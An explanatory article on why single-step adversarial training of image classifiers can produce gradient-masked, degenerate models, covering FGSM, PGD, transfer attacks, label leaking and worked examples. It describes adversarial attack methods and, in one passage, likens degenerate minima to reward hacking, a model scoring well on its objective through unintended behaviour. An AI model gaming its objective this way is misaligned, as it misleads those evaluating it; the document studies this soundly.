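# Why single-step adversarial training can produce gradient-masked models that resist weak attacks but not strong ones

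## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and gradient masking

Adversarial training is a method for making an image classifier withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. During training, an algorithm alters each image to push the classifier towards a mistake, and the classifier then trains on the altered image with the correct label. Single-step adversarial training, the form that needs the least computation, calculates each alteration from one gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's loss (its error score) changes with each pixel value. A classifier trained this way can resist single-step alterations but still fail when an attacker searches a little harder for a damaging one. The usual explanation is that training has left the gradient uninformative near the data, which researchers call gradient masking.

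### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labels a photograph as a panda. When each pixel is changed by no more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, GoogLeNet labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. The effect can survive printing. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows an altered picture of a washer that was printed and photographed with a phone, and that a classifier then labeled a safe.

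Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ even though each value still changes by only $\varepsilon$, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

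A threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Most of this literature measures changes with the maximum norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change that a perturbation $\delta$ makes to any single pixel value. The attacker must keep this norm at or below a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a common choice for small colour photographs, all pixel values may change at once, each up or down by as much as 8 on the 0–255 scale. The permitted images fill a box around the original, which roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, use this box because it is the standard setting for comparing methods, but they say that robustness inside it is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

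A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has only partial information, perhaps just the labels that the model returns, but can still succeed because an adversarial example for one model often fools another. An attack computed on one model and applied to another is called a transfer attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) sent 800 queries to classifiers of handwritten digits hosted by Amazon and by Google, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of these examples and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. The perturbation budget was large (0.3 of the pixel range), but the attackers had no access to either target's gradients.

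### Training against the worst permitted input

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over images $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same problem with an attacker inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

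The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, with the model and the image held fixed. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of adjusting the parameters so that even this worst loss is small. If the worst loss is close to zero for an image, then no permitted perturbation of that image fools the model, whatever method an attacker uses.

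The promise holds only for the true maximum, which in general nobody can compute efficiently. The loss of a neural network can have many separate peaks within the box, and a gradient gives the slope at only one point. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a maximum-norm box is NP-complete for ReLU networks, the common kind built from sums, multiplications and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks can compute any Boolean formula, so a fast and exact attack on all of them would also solve the satisfiability problem, for which no fast algorithm is known. An earlier lemma in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives much the same result for the maximisation itself.

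These theorems describe the worst case, and the problem seems to be easier on trained networks. Mądry and colleagues started an iterative attack from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven inexact attacks with exact solutions on small networks and found that, on average, the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by between 2.04% and 4.65%. Good approximations are therefore possible on many models. However, the loss that an inexact attack reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so such an attack can prove that an adversarial example exists but not that there is none.

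### The fast gradient sign method

The cheapest useful approximation starts by pretending that the loss is linear inside the box. Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Under the assumption,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon$; where it is negative, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\varepsilon |g_i|$. The solution for the whole image is

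$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g),$$

and it raises the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient and one step, and it always spends the full budget on every pixel whose slope is not zero.

When the loss is linear within the budget, FGSM solves the inner maximisation exactly. It is also exact for two-class logistic regression, whose loss is curved but rises steadily with a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s; its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with a budget of 0.25. For a deep network, FGSM relies on the loss being close to linear. They argued that this was a reasonable assumption because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make networks easy to train. Early results supported them,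 as the same budget made one of their deeper networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. But if the loss bends between the image and the edge of the box, the signs of $g$ are correct at $x$ but may be wrong farther out, where FGSM places the altered image.

### Three relatives of FGSM

Step-LL aims at a particular wrong answer. The attacker runs the model on the image, notes the class with the lowest predicted probability, $y_{LL}$, and takes one full step that lowers the loss for that class:

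$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the least-likely target, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same researchers, used it for training. This target addresses the inner maximisation only indirectly, because it moves the image towards the class the model ranks as least likely instead of away from the true one. Its advantage is that it never uses the true label, which a classifier trained on FGSM images can learn to infer from the perturbation.

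R+FGSM, from Tramèr and colleagues, is a single-step attack with a random start. The attacker first moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in a random direction, with $\alpha$ smaller than $\varepsilon$, then computes the gradient at the new point $x'$ and spends what is left of the budget:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

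Here $z$ is random noise with mean zero. The attack still computes only one gradient, but at a randomly shifted copy of the image. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, later trained with a looser version that draws the starting point uniformly from the whole box, takes a step that may be longer than $\varepsilon$, and clips the result back into the box. For $\varepsilon = 8/255$, their preferred step was 10/255.

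Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with several short ones:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point in the box around it.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any pixel that has left the box to the nearest edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $N$ steps are complete.

PGD-10 is projected gradient descent (PGD) with ten steps. It recomputes the gradient at each step, so a misleading gradient at the original image need not ruin the search. An attacker with more time can repeat the attack from other random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model. Wong and colleagues tested their models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

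### What the attacks cost during training

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced single-step adversarial training in 2014. They trained a digit classifier on clean and FGSM images with equal weight, which cut its error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues introduced training on PGD examples, now the standard method, in 2017.

In both methods, the training loop must make new adversarial images for every batch, because the old ones target a model that has since changed. Computing a gradient with respect to the image takes about as much computation as computing the gradient that updates the parameters, since each requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. An attack with $N$ steps therefore adds $N$ gradient computations to the one that ordinary training needs, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. FGSM training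 takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, and training with seven PGD steps takes about eight times as much. On CIFAR-10, they measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for the seven-step version, which is close to this estimate.

On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, the extra computation needed for multi-step adversarial training determined who could do it. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie et al., 2018) used 30 PGD steps, which took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training the baseline network took 38 hours on 128 graphics processors, equivalent to about 200 days on one. Two years earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had brought adversarial training to ImageNet using 50 machines and single-step attacks, mainly Step-LL. They also tried training on iterative examples, which required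 more computation, but they measured no benefit, so computation was not the only reason they chose single-step attacks.

Faster hardware has shortened the times without closing the gap. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained both kinds of model under one protocol, with these average times in seconds:

| Data set | FGSM training | PGD training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,996 | 6,954 | 3.5 |
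| CIFAR-100 | 2,072 | 6,724 | 3.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8,109 | 28,575 | 3.5 |

Researchers still justify work on single-step training by the computation that multi-step attacks require, as Pan (2026) does in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Single-step attacks do save computation, but they may no longer approximate the inner maximisation once a network has trained against them.

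### Gradient masking

FGSM, Step-LL, R+FGSM and PGD all depend on the gradient to find where the loss rises. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead attackers to them.

OpenAI's post illustrates gradient masking with an image classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can change a pixel slightly, see whether the cat probability rises or falls, and so learn which changes make "cat" more likely. If the owner makes the classifier report only "airplane", small changes no longer affect the output, so the attacker can't tell which ones help. But the classifier still mistakes every altered image for a cat that it did before.

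Papernot and colleagues coined the term "gradient masking" in 2016 for defences that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". One of their examples was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. Their substitute models let attackers get around such defences by computing adversarial examples on an ordinary network with informative gradients, then transferring them to the defended model. The researchers tried this on defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier one. FGSM failed when computed directly on the distilled network but succeeded when computed on a substitute.

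They also tested single-step adversarial training by training a digit classifier on FGSM images with a budget of 0.15 and attacking it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of images when computed on the classifier itself and on 38.54% when transferred from the substitute. The transferred attack used less knowledge of the classifier, so its higher success rate is hard to explain unless the classifier's own gradients were misleading. When they raised the training budget to 0.3, the difference nearly disappeared (0.91% against 1.31%), and they concluded that training against larger perturbations was sound. The test did not justify that conclusion, because every attack was FGSM and an iterative attack might still have succeeded.

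*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes defences that mask gradients by smoothing a model's output until the gradient is close to zero. A small gradient hardly weakens FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs and always takes a full step. FGSM fails when the signs are wrong, which can happen if the loss curves sharply close to the image. Tramèr and colleagues counted this as gradient masking too, and argued that single-step adversarial training can reach a degenerate minimum of this kind, where the training loss is low because the attack has become weak.

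## The argument from the training objective: two kinds of minimum

The defender wants a small loss at the worst permitted perturbation, but single-step adversarial training minimizes the loss at the perturbation FGSM produces instead. Tramèr and colleagues argued that some models that solve this substitute problem are not robust at all.

### Replacing the maximum with an attack

With the substitution made, the training problem becomes

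$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y)\big].$$

The objective no longer contains the maximum over perturbations, and the parameters $\theta$ now affect it in two ways. They determine the loss at the altered image $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ and, through the gradient, which altered image FGSM produces.

Suppose the model family is expressive enough to bring this average loss close to zero. At least two substantially different models are then global minima. One is robust, so that no permitted perturbation raises its loss:

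$$L(\theta^*, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0.$$

The other is a model whose loss FGSM approximates badly:

$$L(\theta^*, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues called this a degenerate minimum. The training objective contains only the left-hand side of each line, so both models get the same score. The same reasoning applies to Step-LL, which also takes one step along a linear approximation.

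"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" traces gradient masking to the fact that the parameters determine both how the model classifies images and which images the attack produces. In ordinary training the images are fixed, so the loss falls only if the model classifies them better. In adversarial training the loss can also fall because the attack has begun to produce images that are easier to classify.

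Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the point in a form that covers any attack. Write $L(\theta)$ for a model's average loss under the true worst perturbations and $\hat L(\theta, f)$ for its average loss under the perturbations that an attack $f$ finds. They defined the model's obscurity to that attack as

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f).$$

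Obscurity is never negative, because the loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Testing the attack on more images does not correct the resulting bias, whereas a test set of ordinary images gives an unbiased estimate of a model's expected loss.

The two kinds of minimum also need not have the same FGSM loss. Since $\hat L(\theta, f) \le L(\theta)$ for every model, the lowest FGSM loss in a family is at most the lowest worst-case loss. If even the best robust model keeps a noticeable loss, a degenerate model may have a strictly lower FGSM loss. Robust models of photographs do seem to keep a noticeable loss. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that Uesato and colleagues trained on PGD examples classified only 47% of test images correctly under a gradient-based attack with a budget of 8/255.

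### A one-pixel example

In an example with a one-pixel image and a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale, a perturbation $\delta$ is a number between −8 and 8. The robust model's loss is $0.10 + 0.005\,\delta$. The degenerate model's loss is piecewise linear, with values of 3.0 at $\delta = -8$, 0.03 at $\delta = -1$, 0.07 at $\delta = 1$ and 0.02 at $\delta = 8$.

| Perturbation δ | Robust model's loss | Degenerate model's loss |
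|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| −1 | 0.095 | 0.03 |
| 0 (original image) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The robust model's slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM moves to +8, where the loss reaches its true maximum of 0.14. The degenerate model's slope at the original image is also positive (0.02), so FGSM again moves to +8. The loss there is 0.02, lower than on the unaltered image, while the true maximum of 3.0 is at the opposite end. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of 3.0 means that the model gives the correct class a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 0.14 means 87%.

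The degenerate model has a lower FGSM loss than the robust model, 0.02 against 0.14, but its obscurity to FGSM is 2.98, while the robust model's is zero. The degenerate model's loss is still lower when clean images are added to the training set, as Tramèr and colleagues did. With clean and FGSM images weighted equally, its average loss is 0.035 and the robust model's is 0.12.

If anything, the one-pixel case understates the difficulty. FGSM tries one of the two ends of a single pixel's range, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so FGSM tries only one of the $2^{3072}$ corners of its box.

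### Why random starts matter

An iterative attack can also fail on the degenerate model. With a step size of 2, PGD that starts at the original image, at 0, moves to 2, where the slope is slightly negative, then returns to 0 and repeats this cycle for as long as it runs. Taking more steps or changing the step size does not help. If PGD starts at −5, it follows the slope to −7 and then to the edge of the box at −8.

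| Attack on the degenerate model | Path | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 → 8 | 0.05 (the original image) |
| PGD from the original image, step 2 | 0 → 2 → 0 → 2 … | 0.06 |
| PGD from −5, step 2 | −5 → −7 → −8 | 3.00 |
| R+FGSM, first step +4 | 0 → 4 → 0 | 0.05 |
| R+FGSM, first step −4 | 0 → −4 → −8 | 3.00 |

PGD reaches the maximum from any start below −1 but ends in the trap around 1 from any start above −1. A start drawn uniformly from the box therefore succeeds with probability 7/16, or about 44%. Ten independent restarts all fail with probability $(9/16)^{10}$, or about 0.3%. An evaluator who ran PGD only from the original image would record the degenerate model as robust, no matter how many steps the attack took.

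Tramèr and colleagues designed R+FGSM for this situation. Its random first step is meant to move the attack out of the sharply curved region around the image before it computes a gradient. In this example, a first step of 4 works only in the negative direction, because the slope at −4 leads to the maximum while the slope at +4 leads back to the original image.

Training on R+FGSM examples would favor the robust model over this degenerate one, because their average losses over the two random signs are 0.12 and 1.53. But if the bend moves from −1 to −5, so that the lines join 3.0 at −8, 0.03 at −5, 0.07 at 1 and 0.02 at 8, the slope at −4 becomes positive. Both versions of the attack then end at the original image, and the average loss drops to about 0.06, although the maximum loss is still 3.0. Random starts make a degenerate model harder to construct, because the misleading slopes must cover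 more of the box, but they do not rule one out.

### A weaker attack or a memorised one

A model can also pass the FGSM test by memorising the perturbations FGSM produces. Suppose the loss rises from 0.05 at the original image to 3.0 at a perturbation size of 7, then falls to 0.02 at 8. FGSM with the full budget of 8 reaches only the low loss, so the model satisfies the inequality for a degenerate minimum. Its gradient is still accurate, and FGSM with a budget of 7 would reach the maximum in one step. A network might behave roughly this way by inferring the true label from the pattern of the perturbation. The perturbations would still be harmful, and other networks would presumably misclassify the altered images.

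In the degenerate model from the worked example, by contrast, the gradient points away from the harmful perturbation. FGSM fails on this model at every budget up to 8 because it steps in the positive direction, where no perturbation raises the loss above 0.07.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that real networks behave more like the worked example. Single-step perturbations computed on their adversarially trained ImageNet networks were also weaker than usual against undefended networks, which had never trained on such images. They concluded that this training weakens the attack itself as well as teaching the network to resist it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a perturbation can also transfer poorly just because the two networks differ.

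"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" compares the effect to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designer did not intend. Here the formal objective is a low loss on FGSM images, while the intended goal is a low loss on every permitted image. The comparison fits well in that the model's own gradients determine the FGSM images used to test it. It explains less well how training produces such a model, because gradient descent never receives a signal that rewards a weaker attack.

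### What gradient descent can and cannot see

To see why, differentiate the FGSM objective with respect to the parameters. The altered image depends on $\theta$ only through the signs of the gradient. A sign does not change under a small enough change of $\theta$, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and

$$\nabla_\theta\, L\big(\theta,\, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta),\, y\big) = \nabla_\theta\, L(\theta, x', y)\Big|_{x' = x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta)} .$$

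The right-hand side treats the altered image as a constant. When a sign flips, the altered image jumps to another corner of the box and the loss may jump with it, but the derivative does not capture such jumps. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) treats attack and training as two nested optimisation problems and reaches the related result that single-step training is equivalent to solving the nested problem with the attacker's part made linear along the sign of the gradient.

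A degenerate model must therefore arise as a by-product of training. Each update lowers the loss at the image FGSM produced, and the loss elsewhere changes only as a side effect. If the one-pixel loss is a straight line, lowering the loss at +8 eventually reverses the slope, so FGSM moves to −8 and training lowers the loss there too. If the loss bends near the original image, the slope there can stay positive while the loss at +8 falls. As long as it does, FGSM never produces an image at −8, and no update targets the high loss there.

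### Existence and convergence

Tramèr and colleagues write in their abstract that single-step adversarial training "converges to" a degenerate global minimum, but in the body of the paper they write that it "admits" one. The argument from the objective supports only the second, weaker claim. It shows that a sufficiently flexible model family contains models with a low FGSM loss and a high worst-case loss. Which model gradient descent reaches also depends on the starting parameters, the data, the network and the size of the updates.

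Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir studied ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They identified natural settings in which a robust network that fits the data exists, but training provably ends at one that is not robust. The existence of a solution, good or bad, therefore does not mean that training will find it.

Convergence theorems for adversarial training do exist, but the best known of them leaves the choice between the two minima open. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, considered very wide networks and an arbitrary attack $A$. Let $L_A$ be the loss on the examples that $A$ makes and $L_*$ the true worst-case loss. They proved that, with high probability, gradient descent reaches parameters for which

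$$L_A(\theta_t) \;\le\; \min_{\theta \in B} L_*(\theta) + \epsilon',$$

where $B$ is a region around the starting parameters and $\epsilon'$ is any chosen tolerance. They also showed, for two-layer networks and under further assumptions, that $B$ contains a robust classifier, so the right-hand side can be made small.

The left-hand side is still only the loss under the training attack. Gao and colleagues define attacks broadly enough to include one that leaves every image unchanged. For that attack, $L_A$ is the ordinary training loss, and the theorem gives no guarantee about adversarial examples. A degenerate model satisfies the inequality just as a robust one does. They identified extending the theorem to attacks not used in training as an open problem.

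Lv and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, described the end point more closely for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They showed that the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin on adversarial examples. The result covers both FGSM and PGD training, so it cannot by itself explain why one would end in a degenerate model and the other would not.

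*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves that single-step training succeeds in one setting, where inputs are sums of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary, plus noise. After ordinary training, many neurons in the paper's two-layer ReLU network respond mainly to one pattern but also weakly to all the others. A clean input contains few patterns, so these weak responses hardly affect its classification. But an attacker can push slightly along all the patterns at once, and the weak responses then add up to an error.

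Allen-Zhu and Li continued training with the fast gradient method, a single-step attack that generalizes FGSM to other measures of perturbation size. They proved that this removes the effect of the mixtures and yields a network that makes almost no errors under any perturbation within a stated radius. The proof covers perturbations measured by Euclidean length and, under an extra condition on the dictionary, by the maximum norm.

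The proof covers only a two-layer network with fixed output weights and neurons smoothed by random noise, and single-step training begins only after ordinary training has finished. For an arbitrary attack, Allen-Zhu and Li proved only that the network resists the attack it trained on, and they noted that training with a bad attack need not remove all of the mixtures. The proof also does not establish whether this network could have represented a degenerate solution, so it is unclear whether gradient descent avoided one or none existed. Still, the proof rules out the claim that single-step training must fail.

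In Pan's CIFAR-10 runs, robustness collapsed, but the collapsed network had no better training loss than the robust one, and no barrier separated them. A lower minimum did not pull the network away from robustness in those runs, although the one-pixel example might suggest it would. The near-tie in training loss seems to have mattered more, because almost nothing in the objective pulled the network back.

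### How much room a model has

The argument assumes a family with high expressive power, and a short calculation shows what this has to mean. Suppose the linear approximation at the original image is wrong by at most $e$ anywhere in the box. FGSM maximises the linear approximation exactly, and call its maximum $M$. The true loss at the FGSM image is then at least $M - e$, and the true loss anywhere in the box is at most $M + e$. So

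$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\le\; 2e.$$

If a degenerate model has a gap of 2.98, as in the example, the linear approximation must be wrong by at least 1.49 somewhere in the box. In the example, it is wrong by 3.11 at −8. If the loss is exactly linear, $e$ is zero and no degenerate minimum exists.

For a smooth one-pixel loss whose second derivative is at most $\beta$ in absolute value, $e$ is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ and the gap is at most $\beta\varepsilon^2$. Halving the budget $\varepsilon$ cuts both bounds to a quarter. Single-step training should therefore be safer at small budgets, provided the loss does not become curved enough to offset the reduction.

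Tramèr and colleagues found some support for this among their digit classifiers. One, built only from fully connected layers, stayed very close to linear after adversarial training and was less prone to the degenerate solution than the others. But near-linearity is not a remedy, because a model can have an accurate gradient and still be easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression, on which FGSM is exact, misclassified almost every FGSM image.

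Fitting training data robustly can require more capacity than fitting the training points alone. Gao and colleagues compared families of classifiers by their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. Some families of networks can fit any labels on $n$ training points with a VC dimension of order $n \log n$. To fit the same labels on a whole ball around each point, a family needs a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, where $d$ is the number of input values, which runs to thousands for photographs.

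FGSM training checks only one altered image per original at any moment, not the whole ball. A network might therefore have enough capacity to satisfy the FGSM objective but too little to be robust, in which case the degenerate minimum would be the only good one available. Gao and colleagues did not prove this, and it does not follow directly from their bound, because the FGSM images change as the network changes. This possibility suggests that extra capacity could have opposite effects, letting the loss curve more near the data but also making a robust solution possible.

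### The same argument for stronger attacks

The definition of obscurity can also apply to attacks other than FGSM. PGD is also a fixed procedure that depends on the parameters, so in principle a network could lower its PGD training loss by making PGD fail. The one-pixel example includes a model that does this when PGD has no random start.

Uesato and colleagues tested their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network for a degenerate minimum by attacking it with SPSA, which estimates the slope from the loss at pairs of points a finite distance apart, without using the model's gradient. If PGD training had distorted the loss surface close to each image, SPSA should have found adversarial examples that PGD missed. It succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, and accuracy was higher under SPSA (51%) than under PGD (47%). These results show no sign of a degenerate minimum, though they called the evidence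 "far from conclusive", since SPSA may miss some of the same adversarial examples as PGD.

In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), Li, Chen and colleagues argued that multi-step training also produces gradient masking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on PGD examples with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, then attacked it under a limit on Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The classifier kept 92.8% accuracy against ordinary PGD but 0.0% against a variant that averages the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the image.

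The size of that difference is good evidence that the gradients were misleading, but weaker evidence for a degenerate minimum, because the Euclidean limit of 4.0 permits images outside the box on which the classifier was trained. Inside the box, the new attack lowered accuracy only slightly, to 91.3% compared with 92.5% under PGD. Li and colleagues also saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10. They suggested that its high-dimensional images make even a degenerate minimum hard to reach, but that explanation can hardly apply to single-step training, which does collapse on CIFAR-10.

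The argument allows degenerate minima for every imperfect attack but doesn't predict how often training will end near one. PGD with random starts computes gradients at many points in the box, and a network would have to produce misleading gradients at most of them. FGSM computes a gradient at only one point, the same one in every epoch for a given image.

### Evidence that would close the gap

To show that training reaches degenerate models, researchers first need trained networks on which a stronger attack, within the same budget, finds a much higher loss than the training attack does. This alone would not identify the cause, because a partly robust network with accurate gradients also does worse against a stronger attack. A transfer attack provides stronger evidence when it does more damage than the same attack computed on the network itself, as it did in Papernot and colleagues' test on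 digits.

Measurements of the loss around the data can test the mechanism directly, because the bound above requires a large error in the linear approximation wherever the gap is large. These measurements should be compared with those for the same architecture after ordinary training, since the loss of an undefended network is not perfectly linear either. A suitable measure is the approximation ratio, which is the loss that a single-step attack reaches divided by the loss that a strong iterative attack reaches.

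To learn how a network reached its final state, researchers need checkpoints from the training run, because neither kind of measurement on the finished network shows this. The checkpoints must be close enough together to show whether the network was robust earlier, whether the gradients became misleading before robustness fell, and whether the training loss dropped at the same time.

Testing the claim about the cause requires an intervention. If gradient masking arises because the model's parameters influence the attack used in training, then reducing that influence should reduce masking, even if the attack remains a single step. Tramèr and colleagues proposed doing this by computing some of the training perturbations on other models, whose parameters stay fixed.

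## Comparing attacks on trained models

Researchers can look for a degenerate minimum by attacking a trained network in several ways, all within the same perturbation budget, and comparing the error rates. In 2016, tests of this kind on ImageNet suggested that single-step adversarial training gave useful protection against black-box attackers. A year later, other attacks on the same network showed that the protection was much weaker than it had seemed.

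### The case for black-box safety

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on a mixture of clean and Step-LL images. They drew a new budget for each altered image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the network's first guess was correct.

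| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | ordinary | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Step-LL | adversarial | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative least-likely | ordinary | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative least-likely | adversarial | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Iterative FGSM | ordinary | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | adversarial | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

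The adversarially trained network was 77.6% accurate on clean images and almost as accurate against Step-LL. It also resisted every other single-step attack tested. Iterative attacks, which used up to 20 small steps, removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. Under iterative FGSM, the adversarially trained network was even slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

To see whether black-box attackers could also exploit this weakness, Kurakin and colleagues measured how often images that fooled one network also fooled another. With a budget of 16, the rate was 47–59% for FGSM, 30–46% for iterative FGSM and only 9–15% for the iterative least-likely attack. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they run on, and concluded that poor transfer provides "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

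According to this argument, a black-box attacker can use either iterative attacks, which transfer poorly, or single-step attacks, which transfer well but which the defended network resists. Experiments had shown this resistance only against single-step attacks computed from the network's own gradients, and all the networks in the transfer experiments had ordinary training. Nobody had yet checked whether the defended network also resisted single-step attacks computed on other networks.

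### Label leaking

The same experiments did show one way a single-step test can mislead. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM images instead of Step-LL images, the attack made images easier to classify, raising the model's accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 87.0% on FGSM images with a budget of 16.

This effect is called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation depends on the label. Because a single gradient step is also a simple, predictable transformation, a network trained on many such images can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. The effect did not appear with Step-LL, which never uses the true label. With that method, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on altered ones. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

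"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image generated using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image generated without it. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leaks because the attack caused so many errors on that classifier.

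Label leaking comes from memorised perturbations rather than gradient masking, since the gradient may still be accurate. An attack that does not use the true label should therefore avoid label leaking but not gradient masking.

He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for label leaking more directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They studied CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to iterative attacks during FGSM training. For each image, they picked a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation that should push the network away from that label, and checked whether the network predicted it anyway. A normal network would do so less than 10% of the time. Networks trained with a budget of 16/255 did so more than 90% of the time, and those trained with 8/255 about 40% of the time.

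These networks were mostly responding to the perturbation rather than the image. One of them classified 99.3% of FGSM images correctly, but only 75.9% of clean images and 0.1% of PGD images. When He and colleagues removed one of the 64 filters in its first layer, accuracy on FGSM images fell to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 points. They also shortened the FGSM step for one test image, and found that a small step made the network misclassify the image, while a step close to the full budget helped it classify the image correctly. The loss therefore rises and then falls along the gradient direction, as it does in a model that has memorised its training perturbations.

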